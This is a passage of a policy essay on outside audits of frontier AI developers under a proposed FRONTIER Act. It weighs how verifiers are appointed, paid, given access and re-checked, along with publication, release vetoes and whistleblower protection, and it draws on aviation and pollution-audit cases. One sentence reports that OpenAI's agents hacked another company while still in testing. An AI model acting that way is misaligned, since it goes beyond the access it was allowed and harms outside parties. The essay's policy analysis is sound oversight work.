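Common standards can also protect large companies from competition, because many of the costs don't depend on a company's size. If the audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, over three years they would take up 6% of the spending of a developer at the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold, but 0.6% for one at the $10 billion threshold. The bill reduces this problem by exempting smaller developers from the most expensive duties. However, it would let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so a small company that found a much cheaper way to build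 a dangerous model could escape most of the checks.

The danger seems greater with the planned industry body, since three of the largest developers would write standards for their competitors. They might choose tests that their own models already pass, or that only a very rich company can afford to run. There is no evidence that they intend to, but giving smaller developers and outsiders some votes would make that harder.

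### The choices open to a legislator

A legislator who wants outside checks has at least seven decisions to make. The evidence for most of them comes from other industries.

#### Appointment

A developer that chooses its own verifier can avoid the strict ones. Random assignment would prevent this, and it was part of the experiment in Gujarat that made pollution auditors more truthful. However, a newly assigned verifier would have to spend time learning how the company works. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, so there may be few qualified teams.

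Scholl thinks random assignment would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve verifiers' methods. A legislator could keep some competition by giving more assignments to verifiers who had missed the fewest flaws in earlier work. A cheaper measure is a public register of auditors, which California's AB 1405 proposed. A register makes it easier to exclude a bad auditor, but a developer could still pick the most lenient one listed.

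#### Payment

A developer can pay for a check without paying the checker directly. The NRC charges fees to the companies it regulates, but a company that dislikes an inspector can't hire another. The government could collect a levy and pay private verifiers from a central pool, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Their results don't show how much the pool contributed, however.

The main drawback is that officials would have to set the fees. If they paid $5 million for work that costs $10 million to do well, they would get bad audits. The FRONTIER Act forbids an auditor and a developer to hold a financial interest in each other, but the developer may still pay the auditor's fee, so the auditor could still be afraid of losing the developer's business.

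#### Access

Checkers need to see the model, records of how the company trained it, and results of tests that went badly. Chiodo adds that a million documents can be as useless as none unless auditors can also talk to staff. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers unredacted records at any time, which is much better than letting the developer choose which records they see.

Giving auditors wider access makes it more likely that someone will steal the model or leak trade secrets. Legislators can reduce this risk by having auditors examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises, which is slower and more expensive. The best evidence that this is worth the extra time and money is the FAA's fragmented understanding of MCAS. An auditor can't assess a feature she doesn't know about, though one case can't show how often better access would prevent a disaster.

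#### Re-checking

Government re-checking of verifiers' assessments is probably the best answer to Scholl's objection. Suppose a verifier would lose a client worth $10 million by rejecting a weak safeguard, and $200 million in future profits by losing its licence. If only a disaster would expose a false approval, and the chance of one is 1%, the expected loss from approving is $2 million, so the verifier is better off financially if it approves the safeguard. If the government re-checks a quarter of all assessments and catches half of the false approvals it examines, the expected loss rises to $25 million, which is more than the verifier would lose by rejecting the safeguard.

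Re-checking a quarter of the assessments would raise the system's cost by about a quarter. The Gujarat experiment included re-checks, and its results may apply better to AI than to aircraft, because a second team can run the same tests on an identical copy of the model within days. Judgements are harder to re-check, because two teams could agree on how often a filter fails and still disagree about whether that rate is acceptable.

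#### Publication

Published findings let customers, journalists and other researchers notice what an auditor missed. They can also help attackers, for example by explaining how to get past a filter. Some redaction is therefore necessary, but the developer shouldn't make the final decision about it. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

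Under the FRONTIER Act, the public would see a redacted version of the yearly audit report. Legislators could also let the regulator overrule redactions, though this would take some staff time and lead to many disputes with lawyers. There is little direct evidence about how much publication improves safety. But after the MAX crashes, outsiders learned of many of Boeing's assumptions only because investigators had the legal power to obtain its records.

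#### Veto

A legislator can require approval before release, as the FAA does for aircraft, or let companies release models without approval and give an official the power to stop a model afterwards. Prior approval delays every model, including the many that would have been harmless, and an official who expects blame for a disaster but not for a delay may be too cautious. Stopping models after release is much less burdensome, but it relies on somebody acting quickly when the evidence is incomplete, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after a second crash.

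The case for prior approval is much stronger for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish than for one it could quickly withdraw. A veto over release would come too late to prevent some harms. OpenAI's agents hacked another company while OpenAI was still testing them, so the FRONTIER Act is right to cover development and internal use as well.

The choice of official also matters, because the verifier could only refer a problem to that official. The president can dismiss the Secretary of Commerce, so the Secretary may be reluctant to stop an American company's best model while the president favours self-policing. An independent agency might be firmer, though the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on dismissals makes it harder to protect the agency's leaders from dismissal.

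Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes other options for Congress. One bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security shut down AI systems after certain catastrophic incidents. Another would pause advanced AI development until a new federal safety agency exists. The pause would put the burden of proof on developers, but it would also delay useful work until Congress created the agency.

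#### Protection for dissenting staff

Employees often learn of a danger before any auditor does, as Dan Applegate did with the DC-10's cargo door. Since 2020, American law has forbidden aircraft manufacturers to stop ODA unit members from talking to the FAA. SB 53 protects some AI employees who report serious dangers, and the Utah bill would have let whistleblowers sue. The July summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no such protection.

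Legal protection for employees who report dangers costs little compared with the other measures, but officials would have to investigate mistaken complaints, and employees might reveal secrets that help a competitor or an attacker. A confidential channel to the regulator reduces the risk from disclosing secrets. Evidence that such laws work is limited, because cases like Applegate's show that employees knew about a danger but don't show that legal protection would have led anyone to act on it.

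The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard the protection is to apply, since a court or regulator would need confidential evidence to determine the company's real reason for dismissing them. A company can also get rid of a troublesome outside evaluator by not renewing the contract. Legislators should therefore protect evaluators as well as employees, and require companies to tell the regulator why an evaluator left.
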